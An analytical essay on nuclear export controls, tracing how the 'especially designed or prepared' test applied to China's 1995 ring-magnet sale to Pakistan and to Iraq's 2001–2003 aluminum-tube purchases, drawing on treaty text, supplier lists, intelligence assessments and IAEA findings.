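Defining goods by their properties brings many harmless sales under control. Most customers for a computer-controlled flow-forming machine have no interest in uranium, but the seller must still apply for a license and the customer must explain where the machine will go. Without the list's exemptions, the technical descriptions would cover even more goods. The 1996 edition exempts emeralds and aquamarines from the beryllium entry, magnets for medical scanners from the superconducting magnet entry, and furnaces for semiconductor wafers from the induction furnace entry.

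The suppliers answer that a license requirement is not a ban. Their guidelines say that the controls "are not designed to impede international cooperation" that does not contribute to nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear plants. Governments should refuse a license when the goods would go to such uses or the risk of diversion is unacceptable, and they can approve the rest. This is a fair reply to a manufacturer who fears losing a foreign market, but licensing still involves delay and paperwork. Harmless applications also take up the time of officials who are supposed to find the dangerous ones, which is a serious problem for an office as overloaded as Germany's was.

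Approving most applications can also let dangerous goods through. From 1985 to 1990, the US Department of Commerce licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. Most were dual-use items, and the license records included the Iraqi buyers' claimed uses.

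## China's sale of ring magnets to Pakistan in 1995

The detailed centrifuge entries and the dual-use list already existed when Pakistan bought a large batch of centrifuge parts from China. On 5 February 1996 the *Washington Times* reported that China had sold 5,000 ring magnets to the A. Q. Khan Research Laboratory in Kahuta, the site of Pakistan's enrichment plant. Senator Pressler's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996) placed the article in the US Senate's record, along with a *Washington Post* report of 7 February in which American officials said there was no doubt about the sale.

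The magnets cost about $70,000, or $14 each. They reportedly arrived in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which draws largely on press accounts of leaked intelligence. Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* names the seller as China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation. It also quotes a January 1997 State Department report confirming that "a Chinese entity" had supplied a large number of ring magnets for Pakistan's enrichment program.

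### A loose magnet and the bearing entry

US intelligence officials believed that Pakistan wanted the magnets for the bearings that hold the tops of centrifuge rotors upright. The Zangger Committee had reissued its centrifuge entries in April 1994, eight months before the first shipment. The entry for magnetic bearings, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994), covers especially designed or prepared "bearing assemblies consisting of an annular magnet suspended within a housing". The housing must resist uranium hexafluoride and contain a medium that damps vibration.

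A loose magnet has no housing and no damping medium, so it is not a bearing assembly. Two neighboring entries support this narrow reading. The entry for frequency changers expressly covers their parts and sub-assemblies, and according to the entry for the lower bearing, suppliers often ship the pivot and cup separately from the damper. The entry for magnetic bearings has no such wording. A lawyer could argue that the Committee would have added similar wording if it had meant to control magnets on their own.

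The magnets were arguably covered because the heading above the entry includes components "especially designed or prepared for use in gas centrifuges", and a magnet made to hold up a rotor is a component in the ordinary sense of the word. Most of the entry also describes the magnet rather than the housing, which suggests that the Committee considered the magnet the important part. If suppliers could avoid the control by leaving off the housing, they could again ship a centrifuge in separate crates, as Swiss firms could in 1979.

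The heading applies to the magnets only if they were designed or prepared for centrifuges, and they might instead have been ordinary industrial goods. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* describes them as relatively low-tech items of a kind also used in stereo equipment and windshield wipers. But simple parts can still be EDP. The Committee's introductory note describes even a centrifuge's stationary parts, which are easy to make, as especially designed.

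### What custom dimensions would prove

Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, called the ring magnets "custom-built" in testimony published in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation* (1997). The Los Angeles Times also reported that they were made to fit Pakistan's centrifuge. If so, the seller did not take them from stock.

A custom size shows that the customer had a particular machine in mind, but a loudspeaker manufacturer may also order magnets to its own drawings. To connect the size with a centrifuge, an analyst has to know the centrifuge's dimensions. Western governments probably knew them, because Khan had stolen his designs from Urenco. The table shows how much the magnet's other features, as described in the 1994 entry, could add to the evidence of centrifuge use. The strength given for ferrite, a cheap magnetic ceramic, is a round handbook figure.

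| Feature | Status in the entry | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter no more than 1.6 times the inner diameter | Optional | Weak, because other products can use thin rings |
| Energy product, a measure of magnetic strength, above 80 kilojoules per cubic meter | One of three optional magnetic properties | Moderate, because ferrite magnets reach only about 30, but many other commercial magnets exceed 80 |
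| Magnetic axis within 0.1 millimeters of the geometric axis, or a special requirement for uniform material | Required | Stronger, because a loudspeaker or wiper motor has less need for it |

Alignment matters because an off-center magnet on the rotor's top cap would tug the rotor sideways on every turn, about a thousand times a second. A purchase order that specified this alignment would be better evidence that the magnets were custom-built for centrifuges than one that specified only an unusual diameter. Einhorn gave the senators no measurements and warned that classification rules limited what he could say publicly about particular transactions. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the magnets were custom-built.

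The quantity fits the American account. The entry describes a magnet that pairs with either a pole piece or a second magnet on the rotor, so each centrifuge would need one or two, and 5,000 would be enough for 2,500 to 5,000 centrifuges. The buyer's identity is stronger public evidence of the magnets' purpose than anything known about the magnets themselves, because an enrichment laboratory has little reason to make car parts, the other likely use for an order of that size.

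The seller's business also matters because it bears on what the seller knew. The Swiss forge that made parts for Iraq could say it thought it was making gears. China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation was the import and export arm of a nuclear company and dealt in nuclear equipment, according to Iran Watch's *China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC)*. If it sold custom magnets to Khan's laboratory, it almost certainly knew they were not for stereos. The magnets would then be EDP whether the standard depends on the seller's purpose or the buyer's.

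### What the three governments argued

China's foreign ministry called the reports groundless in February 1996, and in March a spokesman said that China had never sold Pakistan "any nuclear technology or equipment". In April he called the ring magnet story one of the CIA's mistakes. These statements appear in the Wisconsin Project's *China*, a collection of official remarks on nuclear exports. But when Vice Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing visited Washington in February, he did not deny the sale and defended it as "peaceful nuclear cooperation", according to the Congressional Research Service.

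In the negotiations that followed, Chinese officials refused to confirm or deny the sale. They said any such sale would have been a routine commercial transaction unlikely to interest senior officials. They also argued that ring magnets were not on the trigger list.

These positions are hard to reconcile, because selling ordinary merchandise is not nuclear cooperation. If the sale was nuclear cooperation, China's own policy required safeguards, and the Kahuta plant had none. A Chinese government white paper of November 1995 had promised IAEA safeguards on all exports of nuclear materials and equipment.

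Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no treaty obligation by buying the magnets. According to Pressler, Pakistani officials had said as recently as 1995 that the country no longer enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. He thought the purchase proved them wrong, but the magnets alone do not prove that, since a plant making low-enriched uranium also needs spare bearings. Pakistan's claim would not have helped China anyway, because the treaty requires safeguards on exports of EDP enrichment equipment even if the buyer has no plans for a bomb.

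The US government agreed with China about the list. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), the president's press secretary said the magnets were "not specifically on the nuclear suppliers trigger list". But American officials argued that the spirit of the treaty forbade anything that would help a non-nuclear state develop nuclear weapons. A State Department official had said much the same about Emerson's inverters in 1978. The treaty's text also gives the argument some support, because Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other states in any way to make nuclear weapons.

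Pressler went further and told the Senate that an international agreement with the IAEA strictly controlled exports of ring magnets. He overstated the rule, because the suppliers' lists are not binding and the 1994 entry names the bearing assembly, not the magnet.

### The treaty without the list

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, so Article III.2 barred it from sending EDP equipment or material to Pakistan without safeguards. But China belonged to neither the Zangger Committee nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and it had never accepted the suppliers' interpretation of EDP. It was not among the 23 governments that sent the letters announcing the April 1994 text.

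The list therefore gave little support to either side. As with the Swiss valves, the treaty phrase could cover ring magnets even though the list omitted them, so the omission did not excuse the sale. Even if the list had named ring magnets, the United States could have cited it only as evidence of how other parties read the treaty, and China could have replied that it had never agreed to that reading.

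Without the list, the treaty's wording favors the American position if the magnets were custom-built for centrifuges. Something made to fit an enrichment machine is, in the plain sense, "especially designed" for producing enriched uranium. If the magnets came from a standard catalog, the United States would have to rely on Article I or on the treaty's spirit. The Congressional Research Service cautiously described the sale as "apparently in violation of the NPT". The caution is reasonable because the measurements were secret.

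### Why the United States imposed no sanctions

The American decision depended on what Chinese leaders had known, not on whether the magnets were EDP. Under US law, the Export-Import Bank, which helps finance American exports, had to stop supporting business with China if the Chinese government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. The *Washington Post* reported that nearly $10 billion of American deals were at risk.

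Officials disagreed about whether the Chinese government had approved the sale. John Deutch, the CIA director, reportedly thought that Chinese officials at some level probably had. The Commerce and Treasury departments, which had an interest in promoting trade, said there was no solid proof. The administration eventually accepted China's assurance that the central authorities had not known. The White House said that Chinese firms had considerable autonomy and that central authorities might not normally regulate a $70,000 sale. Senator Ted Stevens told Einhorn that he did not see how Beijing could have been unaware.

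Einhorn's account of Chinese export controls makes the assurance somewhat more believable. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that specialized nuclear equipment seemed to need central approval in China, but that firms often exported dual-use goods without asking senior officials. If the company classified the magnets as ordinary goods, it might never have sent the order to Beijing. Its own reading of the design test would then have determined whether the government reviewed the sale. But the seller was a nuclear trading company and the buyer a well-known enrichment laboratory, so an innocent misclassification seems unlikely.

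The State Department announced on 10 May 1996 that it would not impose sanctions, but the United States had interrupted Export-Import Bank financing for China during the dispute. Einhorn said that the United States had approved no loans from the bank to China for three months. The Congressional Research Service describes a shorter interruption, reporting that the Secretary of State asked the bank for a one-month suspension in late February and that the bank had approved a guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft by mid-April.

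### A pledge about the recipient

On 11 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said, "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities" (CNN, *Sanctions averted, China says it upholds nuclear treaty*, 1996). He did not mention ring magnets. Four days later Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that senior Chinese officials had confirmed that the policy would prevent future sales of the magnets. The head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency repeated this in October (*ACDA Director Holum 10/9 Beijing Press Conference*, 1996). Chinese officials had given this confirmation in private, so other governments had only the general public promise to rely on.

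Whether the pledge barred a sale depended on where the goods were going, not what they were. A Chinese official who received another order from Kahuta would need to know only that the plant had no safeguards, and would not have to measure a magnet's alignment, decide whether a loose magnet is a bearing, or ask whose drawing the maker had followed. The pledge could also cover help that is hard to describe in a list of objects, such as machine tools, ordinary steel balls and technical advice. Einhorn told Congress in 1998 that the United States was confident China understood "assistance" to include technology and information (*Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*).

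But the pledge did not define assistance. Magnets for Kahuta's centrifuges plainly qualify and a refrigerator for the plant's canteen presumably does not, but some ordinary electrical equipment would be harder to classify. The pledge also did not cover safeguarded sites in countries with secret weapons programs. The Los Angeles Times gave Iran as an example, and Iraq before 1991 would have been another.

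A rule about the recipient also fails when the seller does not know who the real recipient is. Einhorn described this problem in Chinese chemical exports to Iran, where buyers used front companies, false end-user certificates and chains of middlemen. A buyer of centrifuge parts could do the same. The recipient of the ring magnets was unusually easy to identify because the goods went straight to a laboratory that American intelligence had watched for years.

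The agreement had no enforcement procedures, so other governments had to judge China by its conduct. When new allegations surfaced in October 1996, the United States said it did not conclude that China had broken the pledge, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. In 1998 Einhorn said the United States knew of no Chinese transfers of equipment or material to Pakistan's unsafeguarded program since May 1996.

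China also wrote the pledge into its own rules. In May 1997 the State Council, China's cabinet, forbade Chinese organizations to supply unsafeguarded facilities with nuclear equipment or nuclear-related dual-use goods. The rule therefore barred Chinese firms from selling magnets to Kahuta, whether the magnets were EDP or dual-use. In September China published a nuclear control list that Einhorn described as "substantively identical" to the NSG's trigger list.

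China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997. At that month's meeting, its representative accepted that governments need the authority to refuse exports of unlisted goods that could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. China had still not joined the NSG in March 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). It joined in 2004.

China's 1996 pledge barred it from supplying Kahuta but let it keep supplying a safeguarded reactor in Pakistan, and in 1997 China told the United States that it was not prepared to suspend such projects. The NSG has a stricter condition, which requires safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material and generally rules out new sales of that kind. But that condition applies only to trigger-list items, so an official considering a loose magnet would still have to decide whether it was EDP.

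## The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, 2001 to 2003

The strongest public evidence of the ring magnets' purpose was their destination, because an enrichment laboratory has few uses for such magnets besides centrifuges. Destination was much weaker evidence when American intelligence learned that Iraq was buying strong aluminum tubes. Iraq had tried to build centrifuges before 1991 and might be trying again, but it also made small rockets with aluminum bodies, and the same state organization could have wanted the tubes for either.

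During the two-year argument that followed, officials and newspapers often confused three questions: whether Iraq could make centrifuge rotors from the tubes, whether anyone had designed the tubes as rotors, and whether Iraq was allowed to import them. Iraq could have made poor rotors from the tubes after extensive machining. Evidence collected since then indicates that it ordered them for rockets. United Nations resolutions banned the import for either use.

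*Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright 2003) gives a detailed account of the dispute. Albright publicly criticized the American claims in 2002 and relies heavily on unnamed officials, so his judgments about people's motives warrant some caution. His dimensions for the tubes and rockets are more reliable because Iraqi drawings found after the war match them.

### From Baghdad to a Chinese mill

In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which ran the country's arms production, secretly asked a Baghdad trader named Ahmed al Barak to buy 60,000 tubes. It gave him about $900,000, or $15 a tube. Each tube was to be 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with a wall 3.3 millimeters thick, and made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy hardened by heat treatment. The order also required anodizing, which grows a protective oxide layer on the surface.

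Barak turned to AT&C, a trading company in Amman, Jordan. Its owner, Bashir Ibrahim, who had worked with the commission for 20 years before leaving Iraq, looked for suppliers on the internet. Russian companies asked up to $37 a tube. An Australian dealer, Garry Cordukes, offered $15 and arranged for Kam Kiu, a Chinese aluminum mill near Hong Kong, to make the tubes. Kam Kiu did not make tubes 81 millimeters wide, so Cordukes sent 70-millimeter samples, but the buyers insisted on 81.

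In April or May 2001, an Australian defense official told Cordukes that the tubes might go on from Jordan to Iraq for military use. The official asked for a sample but did not ask him to cancel the sale. The first container, with about 2,000 tubes, left Hong Kong around 26 May. Days later, the Chinese government asked the mill to stop production. Cordukes said plant officials told him that the United States was prepared to use military force to keep the shipment from reaching Jordan. That claim had passed through several people before it reached him. Jordan seized the container in June.

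When Cordukes asked what the tubes were for, Ibrahim said that a Canadian company would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars. A letter from the company, signed by a Bob Abraham, said the same. Albright later telephoned Abraham and found that he was Ibrahim. Like H+H Metalform's cover story about milk separators in the 1980s, the car-parts story showed that the buyer had something to hide. But Iraq could not legally import rocket parts either, so it had reason to lie whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges.

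Iraq then gave the contract to another trading company and added a second order, for a total of 114,000 tubes. The new company's partner in Dubai approached suppliers in Austria, France, Italy, Germany and Turkey without success.

### Which rules covered the tubes

The strictest rules were the Security Council's resolutions after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. According to Albright, Iraq could not have aluminum tubing above a certain strength unless it imported the tubing through the United Nations, used it for a permitted purpose and let inspectors monitor it. Iraq had met none of these conditions. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council on 9 January 2003 that paragraph 24(a) of resolution 687, from 1991, also prohibited supplying Iraq with components of arms. If Iraq had proved that the tubes were for rockets, it would therefore also have proved that it had breached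 the embargo.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers tubes and solid cylinders of aluminum alloy that have an outside diameter of more than 75 millimeters and are "capable of" a tensile strength of 460 megapascals or more at 20 degrees Celsius. Because of the words "capable of," the control also covers metal shipped before the heat treatment that hardens it. Handbooks give the tubes' alloy, 7075-T6, a typical strength of about 570 megapascals, so an exporter could tell from the order sheet alone that the tubes met the description.

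The entry's diameter limit would have excluded Cordukes's 70-millimeter samples, even though Albright lists early centrifuge rotors 58 and 70 millimeters across. But the limit also keeps the entry from restricting ordinary trade, since 70 millimeters is a standard rocket size in the United States and Canada.

The trigger list was harder to apply. The tubes met all the limits on wall thickness, diameter and strength in the March 2000 entry for rotor tubes, which had no limit on length. Whether the entry covered the tubes therefore depended entirely on the words "especially designed or prepared".

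| Rule | Did it cover the tubes? | What an official had to know |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on Iraq | Yes | That the tubes were going to Iraq outside UN channels |
| NSG dual-use list | Yes | The alloy's strength and the tube's diameter |
| NSG trigger list | Only if the tubes were EDP | Why someone had chosen this design |

Whether the Swiss forgings were "especially designed or prepared" depended on whose purpose counted, the maker's or the buyer's. For the aluminum tubes, the choice makes no difference if they were meant for rockets, because neither the mill nor the Iraqis would have designed them for a centrifuge. But in 2001 nobody outside Iraq had the design files that would show this.

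The NSG's lists alone could not have stopped the shipment. The dealer was in Australia, an NSG member, but the tubes left from China, which did not join until 2004. The UN embargo applied to China too, and officials could enforce it without deciding what the tubes were for.

### Could Iraq have made rotors from them?

American intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes to make rotors, according to a book passage reproduced by National Review. The alloy was strong enough for this use. It had a strength of 0.57 gigapascals and a density of 2,810 kilograms per cubic meter, which give a breaking speed of about 450 meters per second under the thin-ring formula. A tube 81 millimeters across would reach that speed at roughly 1,770 turns per second, or 106,000 a minute.

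In June 2003 the *Financial Times* reported that French experts had spun one of the tubes at 98,000 revolutions a minute. Albright calculates that the wall would have moved at about 400 meters per second, close to the limit for this type of aluminum. The stress would have been nearly 80 percent of the alloy's strength. A working rotor would have to run more slowly than the limit. French officials told the IAEA that the experiment had never taken place. Even a successful test would have shown little about the tubes' purpose, because wall thickness does not affect the calculated stress, so a rocket tube of the same alloy could survive the same speed.

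The tubes' length was a bigger problem. A long rotor bends and shakes as it passes certain speeds, unless designers build it from short sections joined by flexible bellows. Albright estimates that a simple rotor of this diameter would have to be shorter than about 400 millimeters, so Iraq would have had to cut each tube. It would also have had to thin the walls and balance each piece.

The resulting centrifuge would have been weak by Iraq's own earlier standards. Before 1991 Iraq had tested a carbon-fiber rotor 614 millimeters long with a wall speed of about 450 meters per second. In theory, a centrifuge's maximum output rises in proportion to its length and to the fourth power of its wall speed. An aluminum rotor 400 millimeters long, running at 350 meters per second to leave a margin of safety, would have had about a quarter of the carbon-fiber rotor's output. Albright gives a similar figure,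 saying Iraq would have needed five times as many aluminum machines to make the same amount of weapon-grade uranium.

Leaks could have made this worse. Some centrifuge experts thought such a narrow machine would lose more UF6 gas from the top of the rotor than Iraq's proven designs. E. von Halle, a retired enrichment expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calculated that a loss rate of 0.1 percent in a comparable centrifuge would raise the number of machines needed for weapon-grade uranium by a factor of about 1.7. A plant that needed 25,000 centrifuges without leaks would then need about 43,000.

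These weaknesses did not rule out a centrifuge program. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, argued in its *Military Intelligence Digest* (MID) that Iraq wanted enriched uranium regardless of the level of technology. In MID's *Iraq* (30 November 2001), the agency estimated that Iraq could build a working cascade within five to seven years if it got most of the tubes. A government under sanctions might well settle for a poor machine if it could not get parts for a good one. But the weaknesses made a centrifuge an odd reason to order this particular tube.

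### What each feature suggested

The table compares the tubes with rockets and centrifuge rotors, using dimensions that Albright collected. The Italian Medusa is the rocket Iraq was copying, and the Hydra 70 is an American one. Gernot Zippe helped develop the Zippe centrifuge in the Soviet Union after the Second World War.

| Object | Length (mm) | Outer diameter (mm) | Wall (mm) | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
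| Tubes Iraq ordered, 2000–2002 | 900 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 |
| Tubes Iraq bought for rockets in the 1980s | 900, cut to 868 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 |
| Medusa rocket | 868 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 |
| Hydra 70 rocket | 916 | 70 | 1.8 | 7075-T6 |
| Zippe rotor of the nearest size | Under 400 | 76 | 1 | Aluminum alloy |

The new tubes matched the earlier rocket tubes in all four respects. Iraq had declared 160,000 of the earlier tubes after the 1991 war. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), an intelligence note of 13 September, records that inspectors found 66,437 of them in 1996 at a factory that was making 81-millimeter rockets. Although the department thought Iraq intended to revive its nuclear weapons program, it considered rockets the more plausible use for the new tubes.

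The main advocate of the centrifuge theory was a CIA analyst whom the press called Joe. He had worked on American centrifuges at Oak Ridge until the program ended in 1985. In July 2001 he told IAEA experts in Vienna that a shortened and thinned tube would resemble an early Zippe rotor. He had first assumed that Iraq would only need to cut the tubes to length, because a cut tube weighed about as much as the rotor he had in mind. When Energy Department experts pointed out that he had left out the end caps and baffle, he reduced the wall to 1 millimeter to offset their weight.

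Thinning the wall to 1 millimeter would have turned more than two-thirds of the metal into scrap. A piece 400 millimeters long weighs about 0.9 kilograms with the original wall and under 0.3 kilograms with the thinner one. A careful buyer might order thick tubes to disguise rotors, as the customer in the film-roller example could. But almost any tube with a thick enough wall could be a disguised rotor, so analysts would need other evidence that this buyer was disguising them.

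The diameter also fitted rockets better than centrifuges. Joe compared the tubes with early Zippe centrifuges, but when a participant at a later briefing asked which one, he admitted that they had come in several sizes and he had chosen the closest. His table comparing the tubes with centrifuges left out the rocket. The buyers insisted on 81 millimeters when the dealer had offered 70, which showed that the tubes had to fit something, and Iraq's existing rocket launchers were an obvious candidate.

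The CIA argued that a weaker, cheaper aluminum alloy would be good enough for a short-range rocket. But the Medusa and Hydra 70 rockets both used the stronger alloy, 7075-T6, and even the Defense Intelligence Agency accepted that it could be suitable for small rocket bodies. According to Albright, the stronger alloy raised the cost by about 30 percent, which mattered little because the tube was a small part of the rocket's price.

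The two sides' technical disagreement was clearest over the tubes' anodized coating. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the coating would protect a rotor from UF6. The Energy Department replied that bare aluminum already resists the gas and that an extra layer would create problems for a centrifuge designer. Suppliers' lists include plain aluminum among the resistant materials. The department also reported that samples had the coating on the outside, whereas the gas would be inside the rotor. In a rocket, anodizing keeps aluminum parts from scraping and sticking as they slide past each other at launch. It also prevents corrosion in storage, which had ruined many of Iraq's earlier tubes.

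The CIA thought the price was suspiciously high, but $15 was less than half what the Russians had asked. Later orders with tighter specifications cost only a few dollars more per tube, and Albright says Iraq had paid similar prices for rocket tubes in the 1980s.

The order for 60,000 tubes was far too large for the centrifuge plant the American agencies described, although the quantity initially looked alarming. The agencies estimated that about 25,000 centrifuges with rotors of this size could produce enough uranium for two weapons a year. Each tube was long enough for two short rotors, so the order could have supplied up to 120,000 rotors, still far too many even if Iraq spoiled half of them. Iraq made about 10,000 rockets a year, so the same order would have supplied its rocket production for six years. A plant of 25,000 centrifuges would also have needed 50,000 end caps and 25,000 lower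 bearings, and nobody detected orders for them.

The Energy Department's comparison of dimensions did not explain why Iraq wanted such tight tolerances, which limit how far each dimension may stray from its specified value. The Defense Intelligence Agency called a tolerance of 0.1 millimeters on the wall excessive for a rocket. The CIA came to rely heavily on this point, especially after Iraq asked for tighter tolerances in its later orders. But the CIA had already concluded that the tubes seized in Jordan were for centrifuges, and those had rough interiors and looser tolerances. Precision in the supplied tube would also be partly wasted on a rotor, since machinists would cut away the tube's surface anyway.

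Other evidence came from how Iraq handled the tubes. The Energy Department noted that Iraq had tested samples by filling them with fluid under pressure, a standard test for rocket bodies, which have to contain burning fuel. A centrifuge builder would want to spin the samples instead. The Washington Post (2003) reported in January that the new tubes carried an inscription that included the word "rocket". The inscription could easily have been faked, but a smuggler who wanted a harmless cover story would probably not choose another banned weapon.

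Both sides also cited Iraq's secrecy. The Defense Intelligence Agency stressed that Iraq was buying through a network of front companies, and one trader used a code name. But the traders faxed the exact specifications abroad, and buyers sometimes advertised for tubes on aluminum-industry websites. Iraq had hidden its centrifuge purchases far more carefully in the 1980s. This mixture of false names and open advertisements is consistent with ordinary military purchasing, because all of Iraq's military imports were illegal.

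### What officials told the public

On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of "specially designed aluminum tubes", which American officials believed were for enriching uranium. The words "specially designed" made a disputed conclusion about the tubes' purpose sound like a description of them. A commentary by the Washington Institute, a policy research organization, quoted the report and said the tubes' specifications were apparently "a strong indicator" of a nuclear program. Its readers could not have known that the same specifications matched a rocket.

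The same day, national security adviser Condoleezza Rice told CNN that the tubes were "really only suited" to nuclear weapons programs. Her claim was much stronger than saying Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and one ordinary rocket with the same body was enough to refute it. Four days later, President Bush told the UN General Assembly that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon".

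The British government was more careful in a dossier it published on 24 September. The government said that international export controls covered the aluminum because it could be used in centrifuges, but that no definitive intelligence tied it to a nuclear program. Prime Minister Tony Blair mentioned the strict controls when he spoke to Parliament that day, but left out this caveat. The dual-use list covers every tube of that strength and size, including those for rockets, so the listing could not show why Iraq wanted the tubes, though an audience could easily take the controls as evidence of Iraq's intentions.

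American agencies set out their disagreement in a classified National Intelligence Estimate in October. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) records that most agencies saw the tubes, along with attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment program. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted both that Iraq was reviving the program and that the tubes were meant for it. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, citing the Energy Department's assessment, the very large quantities, the way Iraq tested the tubes and Iraq's poor secrecy in buying them.

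According to Albright, roughly ten agencies decided the estimate by vote, and the CIA won with support from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several military services. He objects that agencies without centrifuge expertise outnumbered those with it. Voting may be a reasonable way to combine judgments about a foreign leader's plans, but most of these agencies could add little to an argument about the tubes' wall thickness. A standing committee of nuclear specialists could have reviewed the question, but Albright says it never evaluated the tubes.

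In early October, Bush was told in a one-page summary that the Energy and State departments believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, according to the National Journal (2006). George Tenet, the CIA director, later said that the agencies had shared "alternative views" with the administration, as reported in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004). Both accounts date this to around the time of the estimate, weeks after the first public claims about the tubes. The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate a week before Congress voted on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified and unclassified versions after the war and found striking differences.

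### The IAEA's investigation

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002 after four years away. Unlike analysts in Washington, they could examine the evidence needed to apply a design test. They visited the places where Iraq made and stored the rockets, questioned engineers, took samples of tubes and collected contracts, drawings and committee minutes. Another group, including customs investigators and computer specialists, searched trading companies and government purchasing offices. It copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

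ElBaradei answered the three questions about the tubes separately. In his briefing of 9 January 2003, he gave the first results. He said that the tubes' specifications appeared consistent with copying rockets, and that although Iraq could modify the tubes for centrifuges, they were "not directly suitable". He repeated the finding on 27 January, and the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts* (2003) records that he again called the attempted purchase a breach of resolution 687.

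Secretary of State Colin Powell defended the American view before the Security Council on 5 February. He said that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Most of the agencies had voted for that view, but according to Albright it was not the majority view among individual centrifuge specialists. Powell also said that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets and had become tighter with each batch, and he asked why Iraq would go to that trouble for something that "would soon be blown into shrapnel".

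The tube holds the rocket's fuel, and the warhead is a separate part. If corrosion weakens the tube, it can burst during launch and kill the crew. This explains the interest in smooth, protected surfaces, but not why the diameter had to be accurate to a tenth of a millimeter.

In its update of 14 February 2003, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA reported that Iraq was making the rockets but that inspectors were still investigating whether the tubes were for centrifuges. It had asked Iraq to explain the tight tolerances. The explanation appears in the next update, of 7 March, which has the same title. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and over the years several committees studied the problem, each changing the specifications.

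According to Albright, the engineer responsible for the tolerances, who was not responsible for overall costs, told inspectors that he wanted to make the rockets more accurate and keep them from sticking in the launcher, after one had stuck and exploded in a test. American navy researchers working on the Hydra 70 rocket had considered tighter tolerances for the same reason, but chose to make it spin faster as it left the launcher. The records also showed that the first order in 2000 cut the permitted variation in wall thickness to a tenth of the 1980s figure, but later orders allowed twice what the first had allowed.

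The IAEA also brought in centrifuge manufacturing experts from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. They concluded that the purchases were "not likely to have been related to the manufacture of centrifuges" and thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have carried out the considerable redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges. Because the second finding concerns Iraq's abilities, the design records and the history of earlier purchases are better evidence of what Iraq wanted.

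By 17 March, when the inspectors withdrew because war was imminent, they had carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations. The IAEA reported in April that they had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything other than rockets, but that the matter would remain under investigation. The agency estimated that it needed another two to three months to give credible assurance that Iraq had not revived its nuclear program. Applying a design test to one order of tubes had taken months and required powers of access that ordinary licensing offices don't have.

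### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to search for banned weapons. Charles Duelfer, who advised the group for the CIA, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had eliminated its nuclear weapons program after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The group concluded that Iraq's efforts to produce 81-millimeter rockets "best explained" its interest in the tubes, and found no program to design a centrifuge with an aluminum rotor of that size.

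The group interviewed the former heads of Iraq's nuclear weapons and centrifuge programs, as well as the rocket engineers, and none admitted to a nuclear plan for the tubes. Iraqis in American custody had reasons to deny one. But Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge program, had voluntarily handed over the drawings and components he had hidden since 1991, which makes his denial more credible. He said he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing the size of the design Iraq had obtained from Europe.

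The group could test the Iraqi explanation against rocket drawings. In 2000 a committee of 17 had tried to make the rockets more accurate, partly by making them more alike. According to the lead design engineer, the committee allowed the weight of the finished tubes, about 1,828 grams, to vary by no more than 30 grams either way. The group reports that this limit led to the diameters Iraq later specified.

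| | Original Italian rocket | Iraqi drawing, 1997 | After the 2000 committee | Made in Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter (mm) | 81.0 to 81.4 | 80.8 to 81.2 | 80.9 to 81.0 | 80.9 to 81.2 |
| Inner diameter (mm) | 74.4 to 74.9 | 74.1 to 74.5 | 74.4 to 74.5 | 74.4 to 74.6 |

Calculating the tubes' weights supports the engineer's account. Taking 0.1 millimeters off the outer diameter of a tube 868 millimeters long removes about 31 grams of aluminum, and widening the inner diameter by 0.1 millimeters removes about 28 grams. The heaviest and lightest tubes within the committee's limits would therefore differ by about 60 grams, or 30 grams either way. An engineer who started from the weight limit would arrive at almost exactly these diameter limits without considering centrifuges.

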